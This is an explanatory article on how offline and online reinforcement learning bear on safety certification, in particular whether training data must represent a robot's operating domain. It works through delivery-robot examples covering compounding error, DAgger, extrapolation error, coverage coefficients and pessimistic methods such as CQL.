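# Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning in Safety Assurance: Must Training Data Represent the Operating World?

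## Offline and online reinforcement learning, and why certifiers ask about training data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards and penalties that follow them. It may learn offline, from a fixed record of past behaviour such as driving logs, or online, by acting in an environment, usually a simulator. In safety certification, an authority or independent assessor decides from evidence whether a product is safe enough for a stated use. When the product contains a learned controller, certifiers now ask for evidence that the data or simulated situations used to train it match the conditions in which it will work.

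Sidewalk robots can learn to navigate from recorded drives, simulation, or both. Human operators remotely steer Coco Robotics' wheeled delivery robots in several US cities. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), He, Ma and colleagues assembled 3,040 one-minute trajectories from the logs of those drives, about fifty hours of video with matching position and speed, and trained a neural network to drive as the operators had. In the earlier *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), the same group started with 100 hours of navigation video recorded on various robots and then let the network practise in a simulator. The robot in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) learned to navigate in simulation from the start, among randomly generated paths, intersections, walls, obstacles and pedestrians. Sidewalk navigation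 is still far from solved. In *SidewalkBench* (2026), a simulated test of nine navigation models, the best one failed 0.68 times per 100 metres.

Suppose a company wants to run such a robot in a city with snowy winters, but its fifty hours of logs contain no snow. Or suppose it has no logs, only a simulator that an engineer filled with pedestrians using their own judgment. Must the training data be a fair and complete representation of the streets where the robot will drive? That depends on what "fair" and "complete" mean, and on what counts as training data, which differs between the two cases.

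### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each step the robot is in some state, *s*, which consists of its position and speed and whatever around it affects what happens next. It usually observes only part of this state, through its camera and satellite positioning. It takes an action, *a*, such as a change of speed or heading. The world moves to a new state, and the robot receives a reward, *r*, a number the designers have defined, perhaps a small gain for progress and a large loss for a collision. The policy, π(*a* | *s*), is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. In modern systems it is nearly always a neural network.

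A good policy earns reward over time and not merely at the next step. The usual measure is the discounted return,

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian fifty steps from now subtracts about 60 from today's return, so the policy has a reason to slow down early. Training looks for the policy with the highest return on average.

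The average runs over trajectories, that is, over whole sequences of states and actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial, write the probability of a trajectory as

*p*(trajectory) = *d*₀(*s*₀) × ∏ π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *d*₀ describes where journeys begin and *T* describes how the world responds to an action. Both are properties of the world, but the product also includes the policy π, so changing the policy changes the situations the robot meets. For example, a robot that keeps close to the kerb will encounter kerbs more often than one that doesn't. This dependence on the policy causes much of the difficulty with the idea of "representative" data.

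### Four ways to train the same robot

The simplest method is imitation. The engineers take pairs of camera images and operator actions from the log and adjust the network until it gives those actions a high probability. Imitation uses no reward to distinguish skilful actions from clumsy ones, so the developers have to sort them beforehand. For example, He and colleagues removed stretches of the Coco dataset in which a robot drove backwards or a faulty sensor reading made a stationary robot appear to rotate.

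Offline reinforcement learning can use the same log, with a reward attached to each step. It aims to find a policy that does better than the behaviour policy, meaning whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions, rather than copy it. If one operator handles crossings well and another handles crowds well, the learned policy might in principle combine the two. The dataset stays fixed, and the learned policy doesn't act until training is over. So the algorithm must estimate what would have happened if the robot had gone left where every operator went right, without being able to test that estimate during training.

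In online reinforcement learning, the policy acts, the algorithm updates it based on the result, and the updated policy acts again, so each version of the policy gathers data for the next. Levine and colleagues treat this loop as the natural form of reinforcement learning but also as one of the biggest obstacles to its adoption, because gathering experience is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or healthcare. Simulators are appealing because a simulated collision does no real harm. The loop can also run on a real street or a closed test track, where the physics is right by definition, but some of the training data will be real accidents or near misses.

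These categories overlap in practice. Many algorithms store old experience and reuse it while collecting more, and the 2025 sidewalk system began with imitation and finished with online learning in simulation. Assessors should also check whether a method labelled "offline" really is. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026) states that existing offline methods rely on undocumented online interaction to choose their hyperparameters, the settings that govern the learning process. If a developer trained twenty policies from a log and kept the one that drove best in a simulator, the simulator's faults are relevant because it was used to select the product, even though no policy learned in it.

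### The two senses of "offline" and "online"

"Offline" and "online" have different meanings in certification documents. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines offline learning as learning in which the developer freezes the model at the end of development. In online learning, the model's parameters keep changing during operation, based on data that the system acquires in service. These definitions do not depend on whether the developer used a fixed dataset or an interactive simulator.

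| How the robot learns | Research term | Certification term |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed log, then frozen | Offline | Offline |
| In a simulator, then frozen | Online | Offline |
| On a test track, then frozen | Online | Offline |
| From a fixed log, then continuously on customers' streets | Offline, then online | Online |

The second row is the one that confuses people. A policy may train online for millions of steps in a simulator, but certifiers still consider it offline-learned because it doesn't change after delivery. "Learning in operation" is a better name for what certifiers call online learning, because "offline" and "online" can then keep their research meanings.

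Confusing the two senses can make a safety argument address the wrong problem. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) discusses reinforcement learning as a technique by which a system reconfigures itself in service, so it may decide differently tomorrow than it does today. This is a serious difficulty for systems that learn in operation, but not for a frozen policy, because its weights don't change after the assessor examines them.

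The confusion can also lead people to misread standards. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, 2025) reports that the draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 will initially focus on "offline supervised learning" and does not currently address online learning. That initial focus excludes simulator-trained policies because supervised learning uses examples labelled with the correct answer, while a simulator supplies rewards. A reinforcement learning researcher might instead conclude that the draft excludes these policies because they learned online. EASA's concept paper likewise defers reinforcement learning to a later update. The vocabulary certifiers now apply to training data therefore developed around supervised learning, chiefly for classifying things in images, and whether it fits policies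 is open to argument.

### Why a frozen policy still raises the question

If the policy no longer changes, why not certify it like any other software? Conventional assurance starts from written requirements. For example, a requirement might be that a robot shall stop when a person stands within a metre of its path. A programmer writes code to do this, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to the code and its tests. EASA calls this development assurance, meaning planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. Bragg and Habli describe the resulting safety argument as resting on predictable behaviour for given inputs in a defined environment.

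A neural network policy consists of perhaps millions of numerical weights, set by an optimisation process run on logs or simulated episodes, and has no line of code for stopping. If the robot stops for a person in a wheelchair, this may be because the log included wheelchairs, or because the network treats wheelchair users enough like pedestrians on foot. A reviewer cannot tell which by reading the weights. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, calls the older requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems.

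EASA proposes to keep requirements for the system as a whole and add what it calls learning assurance for the parts that learn. Learning assurance is meant to find errors in the learning process, so it covers whether the "data or scenarios" used in development are correct, complete and representative. A requirement to stop for people, for example, would still stand, but the developer would also have to show how training could have produced a policy that meets it. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness.

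The word "scenarios" matters for online learning, where there may be no dataset to inspect before training begins. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper on reinforcement learning, treat the environment as the system's specification, made up of the actions, rewards, observations and states that the designer has allowed for. On this view, the simulator serves part of the purpose of a requirements document for ordinary software. If it contains no cyclists, the policy gets no practice with them, even if a carefully written requirement covers them. The demand for evidence about training data therefore applies to simulator-trained policies too, but the evidence concerns the program that generates the situations rather than a stored file.

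### Representativeness and completeness

Comparing data with the operating world requires a definition of that world. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For the delivery robot, it might include pavement widths, weather, lighting, crowd density and maximum slope. EASA's version gives the range and distribution of each operating parameter and records dependencies between parameters. For example, ice does not occur outdoors at 25°C.

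EASA calls a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs the system will receive. A dataset that includes every condition can therefore still be unrepresentative if some appear too often or too rarely. Here, "fair" means representative, whereas EASA defines fairness as equal opportunity and non-discrimination.

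The two properties come apart easily. Suppose the ODD covers dry, rainy and snowy weather, and count the trips per hundred:

| | Dry | Rain | Snow | Representative? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual operation | 90 | 9 | 1 | | |
| Log A | 91 | 9 | 0 | Very nearly | No |
| Log B | 34 | 33 | 33 | No | Yes |
| Log C | 90 | 9 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Log D | 50 | 50 | 0 | No | No |

Log A would match operation exactly if one trip in a hundred were changed, while log B would need fifty-six changed. But log A contains no snowy trips, and if snow is where the robot slides into the road, log B is plainly the better one to train on. Sampling trips at random from operation does not prevent this problem. If one trip in a hundred is snowy, a random sample of a hundred trips has about a 37 percent chance of containing no snow, and it takes about three hundred trips to bring that chance below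 5 percent.

Developers who write data requirements do not always aim at both properties. In an invented but detailed example, de Cacqueray and colleagues consider a camera system that detects aircraft approaching a tanker to refuel and must operate under clear and cloudy skies. They refine this requirement into four lighting conditions, sunny or cloudy in the morning or afternoon, and then require each condition to make up 25 percent of the samples in the training set and in most of the test sets. This guarantees that all four conditions appear, but the dataset is representative only if tankers refuel equally often in each, and the example gives no reason to think they do. De Cacqueray and colleagues do, however, include representativeness among the qualities to verify.

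The sidewalk researchers deliberately made their training data unrepresentative. Straight-line driving dominated the Coco logs, so He and colleagues discarded much of it and kept a larger share of turns, stops and other less common behaviour. They also generated artificial sequences in which the robot drifts off its path and returns, because the operators had seldom made such mistakes. On a test set of perturbed drives, adding those sequences cut the error in predicted position one second ahead by about 30 percent. The test disturbances were also artificial, so the figure is weaker evidence about real drifting than it looks. Still, the network improved in situations that the original logs barely covered.

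The weather table doesn't show that the frequency of some conditions depends on who is driving. The robot has no effect on snowfall, but its driver affects how often it drifts off the pavement. A detector that draws boxes around aircraft has little influence on which images come next, so it is reasonable to speak of the distribution of its inputs. A driving policy, however, helps produce its own inputs, through the π in the trajectory formula. The Coco logs could therefore match the human-operated service in every proportion and still misrepresent the same service once the network takes over, because a network that steers slightly worse than the operators will be on the grass more often than they were.

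## How a policy trained on fixed data fails outside that data

When the robot strays onto the grass, its network has to act where the operators seldom drove, so its next action is more likely to be wrong than it was on the pavement. This is called compounding error, and it can affect any policy that learned by copying a log. Offline reinforcement learning adds a second problem, extrapolation error. The algorithm has to estimate the value of actions that nobody in the log took, and it tends to favour the ones it has overvalued. This happens during training, whereas compounding error appears once the robot is driving.

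### How small steering errors compound

Suppose the operators kept to the middle of the pavement. The network copies them well there, but occasionally it steers too far right and ends up 30 centimetres off centre. The log contains few images from that position, so the network's next action depends on how it generalises from images of the middle. If it steers too far right again, the next image will be even less like those in the log. Testing the network on held-out logs won't reveal the problem, because the operators kept to the middle in those logs too.

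Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

*J*(learned policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + ε*T*²

Here *J* is the expected total cost of a run of *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. The bound contains *T*² because the policy can make its first mistake at any of *T* steps, and that mistake can affect up to *T* steps. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be at most ε*T*.

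With ε = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, which is a little over three minutes of driving at five decisions a second, the expected extra cost is 0.1 if mistakes have no after-effects. The bound is 100. If the first mistake ruined every later step, the average would be about 48 ruined steps, which is below the bound but still nearly five hundred times 0.1. About nine runs in ten would be flawless, and the other would go wrong for roughly half its length on average. An assessor who watched five runs would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no mistake.

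Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost grows with the square of *T*. Removing the square therefore requires either further assumptions or a different kind of data.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes the training data. The expert drives first, and the engineers train a policy on the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The engineers add these labelled states to the earlier data, retrain on all of it and repeat. Finally, they keep the policy that did best in validation.

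Suppose a policy has error rate ε on the states it visits itself, and that taking one wrong action and then letting the expert drive adds at most *u* to the cost of expert driving throughout. The policy's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most *u*ε*T*, which is 0.1 with *u* = 1 and the numbers above.

The contrast between 0.1 and 100 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. DAgger's ε covers more kinds of state, so the same network may not be able to keep it as low. The guarantee for the full algorithm also adds a constant, which doesn't grow with *T* but could easily exceed 0.1. And *u* is small only where the expert could recover from the mistake, for example by driving the robot from the grass back to the pavement. Recovery is impossible once the robot has rolled off the kerb in front of a bus. In the worst case *u* is as large as *T*, and the bound is ε*T*² again.

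Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering. Training on more laps of this person's driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, a policy trained on the planner's play often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its data never included standing right next to one.

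The extra laps were representative of expert driving, but more of them would have been just as useless. The policy needed examples of situations that the expert was skilled enough to avoid. The artificial drifting sequences that He and colleagues used for the sidewalk robots addressed the same gap without letting the network drive. DAgger lets the network drive and make mistakes, which is one reason developers add simulated interaction to imitation.

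### When copying does better than the bound suggests

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the usual reading of these results is too pessimistic for a large class of problems. On that reading, a policy copied from a fixed log degrades with the square of the run's length, and interaction fixes this. They train the policy by behaviour cloning, the standard name for imitation by ordinary supervised learning, and use the logarithmic loss. This loss adds a penalty of log(1/π(*a* | *s*)) for every recorded action, so the penalty is large when the policy gives a low probability to something the expert did.

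Their analysis considers the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a whole run. Until the first departure the two runs are identical, so this probability is the same whichever of them is driving. The move from the expert's states to the learner's, which produced the extra factor of *T* in the older argument, therefore costs nothing. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

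8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

where *n* is the number of recorded runs, *R* the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| the number of candidate policies. The length of the run does not appear. If the robot earns reward at every step, *R* grows in proportion to *T*, and so does the loss, but the square has gone.

The policy in the numerical example still has about a 9.5 percent chance of departing from the expert at some point, and the departure may still ruin the run. But the engineers need no more recorded runs to hold that chance at 9.5 percent over 2,000 steps instead of 1,000, because each longer run also gives the network more training data. So ε falls as *T* rises, whereas the older bound treated it as fixed.

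The result requires that the set of candidate policies include the expert's own and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as most neural policies do. If the expert's choices are partly random and the policy earns reward at every step, the number of runs needed can again grow with the square of their length. The number can also depend on length again if no candidate policy matches the expert. A log from many human operators fits these conditions poorly, because two operators sometimes steer differently in the same scene and nobody can verify that the network can represent what they did.

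In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run in a simulated walking task or the Atari game Beamrider. However, they gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, which guaranteed that the condition about candidate policies held. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences required a more complex expert, and the shortfall grew.

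They also proved that for some classes of policies, interaction with the expert cannot improve on their bound. In other cases it can help greatly. In one of their constructions, the expert's first move is random and complicated, but the move that corrects a bad start is simple. An offline learner has to learn the complicated first move, while an online learner can get that move wrong and learn the simple correction instead.

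### Why continuous actions can make it worse

A steering angle is a real number, so a policy that outputs 12.01 degrees where the expert chose 12.00 has departed from the expert. If such small differences count, every run departs at the first step, and a bound on the probability of any departure is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, make this objection to both the older analysis and that of Foster and colleagues. They also prove that in some control problems, the error during execution exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05 to the power of *T*, up to a ceiling. Here *T* is the number of steps, so 1.05 to the power of *T* is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

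A simplified version of their argument uses a single number, *x*, for the robot's deviation from its path. Each step changes the deviation to ρ*x* + *u* in one possible world and to −ρ*x* + *u* in the other, where *u* is here the steering command and ρ is slightly greater than 1. The expert knows which formula is right and keeps *x* at zero, so the log contains no deviations from which the learner could work out the sign. If the learner steers in proportion to the deviation, with *u* = *kx*, each step multiplies *x* by either *k* + ρ or *k* − ρ. No choice of *k* makes both smaller than 1 in size, so in at least one of the two worlds any deviation grows at every step.

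Surprisingly, the full result also holds for stable systems, in which disturbances die away if the robot does nothing. It covers any learning method that returns a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. This includes offline reinforcement learning, so access to rewards doesn't help. For some unstable systems, the factor rises to 2 to the power of *T*, and no method that learns only from expert runs can avoid this.

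These are worst cases, constructed deliberately for the proofs. The walking task in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, and it showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid it. Plain cloning works if the expert's runs spread widely enough around the usual path, because the log then includes what happens after a deviation. In their simulations, policies that commit to a short sequence of actions at a time (action chunking) avoided exponential growth. Random actions also avoided it, and they outperformed every learned policy because they left the stable system close to its natural behaviour.

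In one of these simulations, the policy's error on held-out expert data fell as training continued, but the policy performed increasingly badly when it was run. A developer who reported only the held-out error would have made the policy appear to be steadily improving.

### How value learning comes to prefer untested actions

To improve on the recorded behaviour, most offline reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each action. The function *Q*(*s*, *a*) gives the return the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. Q-learning, the classic way to estimate it, goes through recorded steps one at a time and applies the update

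*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where the maximum runs over all actions *a*′, and α, the learning rate, sets how far each update moves the old estimate towards the new one. The state *s*, action *a*, reward *r* and next state *s*′ all come from the log. The action *a*′ does not. It is whichever action currently has the highest estimated value in *s*′, whether or not any operator ever tried it there.

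Suppose the robot is at a kerb with a car approaching, and it can wait or cross. Operators always waited in this situation, so the network learns the correct value of 10 for waiting from the log. Crossing would return −100, but the log has many crossings of empty roads, all of which went well, and the network generalises from these to give crossing a value of 12. The algorithm selects crossing because its estimated value is higher. Training doesn't correct the estimate because the log has no example of crossing in front of an approaching car.

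The error then moves backwards. With γ = 0.9 and no reward along the way, the values of the places leading to the kerb are as follows:

| Place | Correct value | Estimated value | Return if the robot crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the kerb | 10 | 12 | −100 |
| One step earlier | 9 | 10.8 | −90 |
| Two steps earlier, at a corner | 8.1 | 9.72 | −81 |

Now suppose the robot could also take a side street at the corner, which the operators often used and which is worth 9. The side street is the right choice because the kerb is worth only 8.1, but the algorithm estimates the kerb at 9.72 and prefers it. Both options appear many times in the log, so an audit of the corner alone would find nothing missing. The error comes from a gap in the data two steps later.

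The network could just as easily have undervalued crossing, which would have caused no harm in this example. But taking the maximum favors overestimates. If two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the larger estimate averages 11. With many actions, or a continuous range of them, at least one estimate is more likely to be far too high.

In online learning, the same overestimate is fairly harmless, at least in a simulator, because the robot tries the crossing, receives the −100, and lowers its estimate. A robot that learns only from a fixed log can't try the crossing to correct the estimate.

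### The experiments that isolated the problem

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave extrapolation error its name and showed how severe it could be. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time for continuous actions, which trains one network (the critic) to estimate values and another (the actor) to output the action that the critic rates highest. In principle DDPG can learn from data that any policy collected. The test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the learner trained without acting in the simulator. It did so on three kinds of data:

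- **Final buffer:** everything that another DDPG agent had experienced over a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions to give variety.
- **Concurrent:** the growing record of a second DDPG agent that was acting and learning at the same time, so that both trained on identical data.
- **Imitation:** a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task.

The offline learner did much worse than the agent that supplied the data in all three settings, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. On the expert data, it overvalued actions that the expert never took, so it soon began to choose them, and it failed to learn the task. Its value estimates were also unstable on the noisy final buffer, despite the variety of that data.

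In the concurrent setting, which is the most instructive, both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the offline agent performed much worse in every trial. When the acting agent overvalued a movement, it tried that movement, and the disappointing result was added to the shared data. Movements that only the offline agent overvalued went untested. The same dataset was therefore adequate for one policy but not for the other, which suggests that adequacy depends on the policy as well as the data.

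Fujimoto and colleagues identify two causes of the error besides missing actions. When outcomes are partly random, a small sample can give inaccurate estimates of their probabilities. Training also draws steps uniformly from the log, so the critic fits situations that are common in the log best, even if the new policy mostly encounters rare ones. Reweighting the log can help with this mismatch, but not with situations the log doesn't contain.

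Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, takes the maximum only over actions similar to those in the log. A separate network proposes these actions, and the algorithm adjusts them slightly and picks the one the critic rates highest. The method matched or beat the agent that supplied the data in every test. In one test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30 percent of the time and noisily otherwise. The method did far better than that expert, while plain imitation did poorly. Imitation was still the best choice on clean expert data.

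*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up study, found the same weakness in Atari games, where the agent chooses from a small set of joystick moves. When trained on data from a single policy, the existing algorithms performed worse than that policy. The algorithms whose value estimates stayed stable performed best.

### Whether current methods still fail this way

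Serious offline methods now add some protection when they run Q-learning on a log. According to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026), methods commonly either keep the policy close to the recorded actions or train the critic to discourage actions the data don't support. The second is a form of pessimism, whose guarantees depend on how well the data cover the policy.

*RankQ* (2026) reports that without such protection, ordinary value learning on a dataset with poor coverage still overestimates unfamiliar actions and can make training fail completely. It also criticises Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a popular pessimistic method that lowers the values of the policy's own actions relative to those in the data. Because this reduction has no limit, long training can drive values far too low. CQL also favours recorded actions over all others, even where another action is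 better.

The failure in the kerb example can also return when a newer technique gives the critic more influence. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that build an action gradually out of random noise, with a nudge towards actions that the critic rates highly. One way of computing the nudge produced the actions with the highest estimated values, but those actions were also the furthest from anything in the dataset and did not perform well.

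*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, reports that even a plain Q-learning critic performed strongly when it only ranked candidate actions proposed by an imitation policy. This suggests that much of the danger comes from letting an optimiser search the whole range of actions and exploit the critic's mistakes. A critic that is wrong about crossing in front of cars does less harm if crossing is not among the candidates.

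Developers may also be able to detect the problem. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) takes recorded actions in a simulated puzzle task, shifts them towards random ones in six stages, and compares the predicted returns with the returns from running the policy. Disagreement between two critics ranked the six stages in the same order as the size of the prediction error, except for one neighbouring pair. Six averages from one task are weak evidence that disagreement would work as a safety monitor, and two critics trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Still, disagreement is worth investigating as a warning sign because developers can compute it without new interaction.

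Constraining a policy's choice of actions during training does not eliminate compounding error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the states in a dataset for a simulated running robot with the states that trained policies visited. Policies trained with two established methods that guard against untested actions, including CQL, still entered states outside the data, some of them extremely bad. The policies had not learned how to act in those states during offline training, so they could drift further from the data.

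Mao and colleagues add noise to recorded states and train the policy to return from the resulting states to good states in the data. Their robot stayed almost entirely within the recorded range. The method uses a learned model of how the robot moves, so its success depends partly on that model's accuracy. But it addresses failures that restricting actions cannot prevent. A gust of wind or a careless passer-by can push the delivery robot off the pavement even if it chose only actions that the operators had taken in the same place.

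## How much of the world an offline dataset must cover

In the experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues, the same dataset was enough for one agent and too little for another. Researchers measure this with the coverage coefficient, or concentrability, which compares a dataset with one particular policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it as the smallest number *C* for which

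*d*(*s*, *a*) / μ(*s*, *a*) ≤ *C*  for every state *s* and action *a*

Here μ is the share of the log's steps in which the robot was in state *s* and took action *a*. The share *d* is the same quantity when the policy controls the robot, with later steps weighted less, as in the discounted return. So *C* is the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state-action pair to how often the log contains it. Both shares add up to 1 over all pairs, so *C* is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if the log has the same proportions that the policy would produce.

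Suppose a cyclist swerves onto the pavement and the right response is to stop and reverse. The new policy always does this, but the operators did it in only 1 percent of such encounters. If the encounters are equally common in the log and in operation, the ratio is 100, and so is the coefficient if no other pair has a higher ratio. If the encounters are also ten times rarer in the log than in operation, the ratio is 1,000. If no operator ever reversed, the ratio is infinite. A high coefficient does not always mean few examples, because a log of a million encounters would still contain 10,000 reversals at a coefficient of 100.

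The four weather logs show that the coefficient treats the two properties that certifiers ask for differently. If we ignore actions, log C, which matches operation, has a coefficient of 1. Log B has a third of its trips in each kind of weather, and its coefficient is 90/34, or about 2.6. Log A nearly matches operation but has no snow, so its coefficient is infinite. By this measure, a developer can make up for wrong proportions by collecting more of the same data, but not for a missing condition.

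### Covering every policy, or one good one

Older guarantees for offline reinforcement learning required a small coefficient for every possible policy. Ordinary Q-learning can favour any action whose value it overestimates, as in the kerb example. To rule that out with data alone, the log would have to include what happens when the robot drives into traffic, because some possible policies do that.

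This requirement can quickly become impossible to meet. On a route with twenty left-or-right choices, where each sequence of choices leads somewhere different, there are 2²⁰ end points, or about a million. For each end point, some policy always goes there. The log's final steps are split among all the end points, so at least one gets no more than a millionth of them, and the coefficient for the policy that goes there is at least a million. Real streets rejoin, which lowers the number of end points, but fifty hours of delivery drives would still fall far short of the requirement.

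Covering one good policy is much easier. If a competent operator drove the route well, the log has a coefficient near 1 for that way of driving, even if it covers other ways poorly. But the good policy is not known in advance, so the algorithm needs a way to keep errors about poorly covered behavior from distorting its choice of policy.

### How pessimism reduces the requirement

Pessimistic algorithms value each action at the low end of what the data allow. In the simplest case there is a single decision, such as which of ten ways to take around some roadworks, with a reward between 0 and 1. Rashidinejad and colleagues score each action by its average reward in the log minus a penalty:

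score = average reward − √( log(2*A*/δ) / (2*n*) )

where *A* is the number of actions, *n* the number of times the log contains this one, and δ the accepted probability that some score is too high. With ten routes and δ = 0.05, the scores might be:

| Route | Times logged | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 900 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Bad route that went well once | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | −0.73 |
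| Better route, rarely tried | 4 | 0.70 | 0.87 | −0.17 |
| The same better route, tried more often | 50 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

An algorithm that picks the highest average takes the bad route because of one lucky trip. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this can happen even if the best action makes up more than nine-tenths of the log. The pessimistic algorithm takes the usual route and switches to the better one when there is enough evidence for it. It doesn't need to learn how bad the bad route is, so the log can cover bad choices poorly as long as it covers a good one well.

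Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts a penalty Γ for uncertainty, and chooses the action with the highest result. If Γ is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, which must hold with high probability, then

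shortfall ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path)

where the shortfall is the difference in return between the best policy and the learned one. The proof has three parts. The learned policy earns at least its estimated value, because no estimate is too high. That estimated value is at least as high as the estimate for the best policy, because the algorithm chose the maximum. And the estimate for the best policy is too low by at most 2Γ per step, one Γ for the estimation error and one for the penalty. Uncertainty about the places where the learned policy goes has dropped out of the bound.

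The theorem does not assume that the log covers anything, but if the log omits the best policy's path, Γ is large there and the bound is very weak. The theorem does assume that the log comes from the same environment in which the policy will work, so it would not apply to drives recorded before the company changed the robot's tyres. It also needs a valid Γ, and Jin and colleagues construct one for problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. That linear model does not describe camera input from a busy street well.

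Rashidinejad and colleagues express their own guarantee with the coverage coefficient. For a problem with *S* states and a log of *N* steps, the average shortfall of their algorithm is at most about

√( *S* *C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ *N*) )

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here *C* is the coefficient for the best policy alone, and doubling it doubles the data needed for the same bound. With 1,000 states, *C* = 100, γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, a shortfall of 1 percent of the largest possible return needs about 10¹⁵ steps. Part of that is slack in the analysis. But they also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can manage with fewer than roughly 10¹¹, which is over 600 years of driving at five decisions a second.

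An infinite coefficient is also less serious in their theory than it looks. A single missing pair makes *C* infinite, even if the policy would meet it only once in a billion steps. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that the analysis can set aside badly covered pairs and add a loss that depends on how often the best policy visits them. If the visits are rare enough, the average return hardly changes. This is reasonable when the goal is a high average return, but a collision might happen during one of those rare visits.

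### What conservative Q-learning adds up

The algorithms above count how often each state appears, which is useless for camera images because no two are identical. CQL avoids the counting. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the critic to minimise

*w* × [ average *Q* of the policy's actions − average *Q* of the recorded actions ] + ½ × average of (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − target)²

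All the averages use states from the log. The squared part is ordinary value learning, with a target of the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action. The average over the policy's actions lowers the value of the actions the policy would currently take, and subtracting the average over recorded actions raises the value of what the operators did. Where the policy's actions match the operators', the two averages cancel. The weight *w* sets the strength of the correction.

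If the critic could store a separate value for each pair, calculus would give the minimum directly:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = target − *w* × ( π(*a* | *s*) / β(*a* | *s*) − 1 )

where β is the fraction of the time that the operators took action *a* in state *s*. The ratio π/β is the action part of the coverage coefficient. If the policy always reverses for the cyclist and operators did so 1 percent of the time, CQL lowers the value of reversing by 99*w*. Crossing in front of a car, which no operator did, has no recorded target to hold its value up, so the value keeps falling until it is below that of waiting. CQL therefore discourages the dangerous crossing and the correct emergency manoeuvre for the same reason, and only the recorded outcomes of reversing can offset the penalty.

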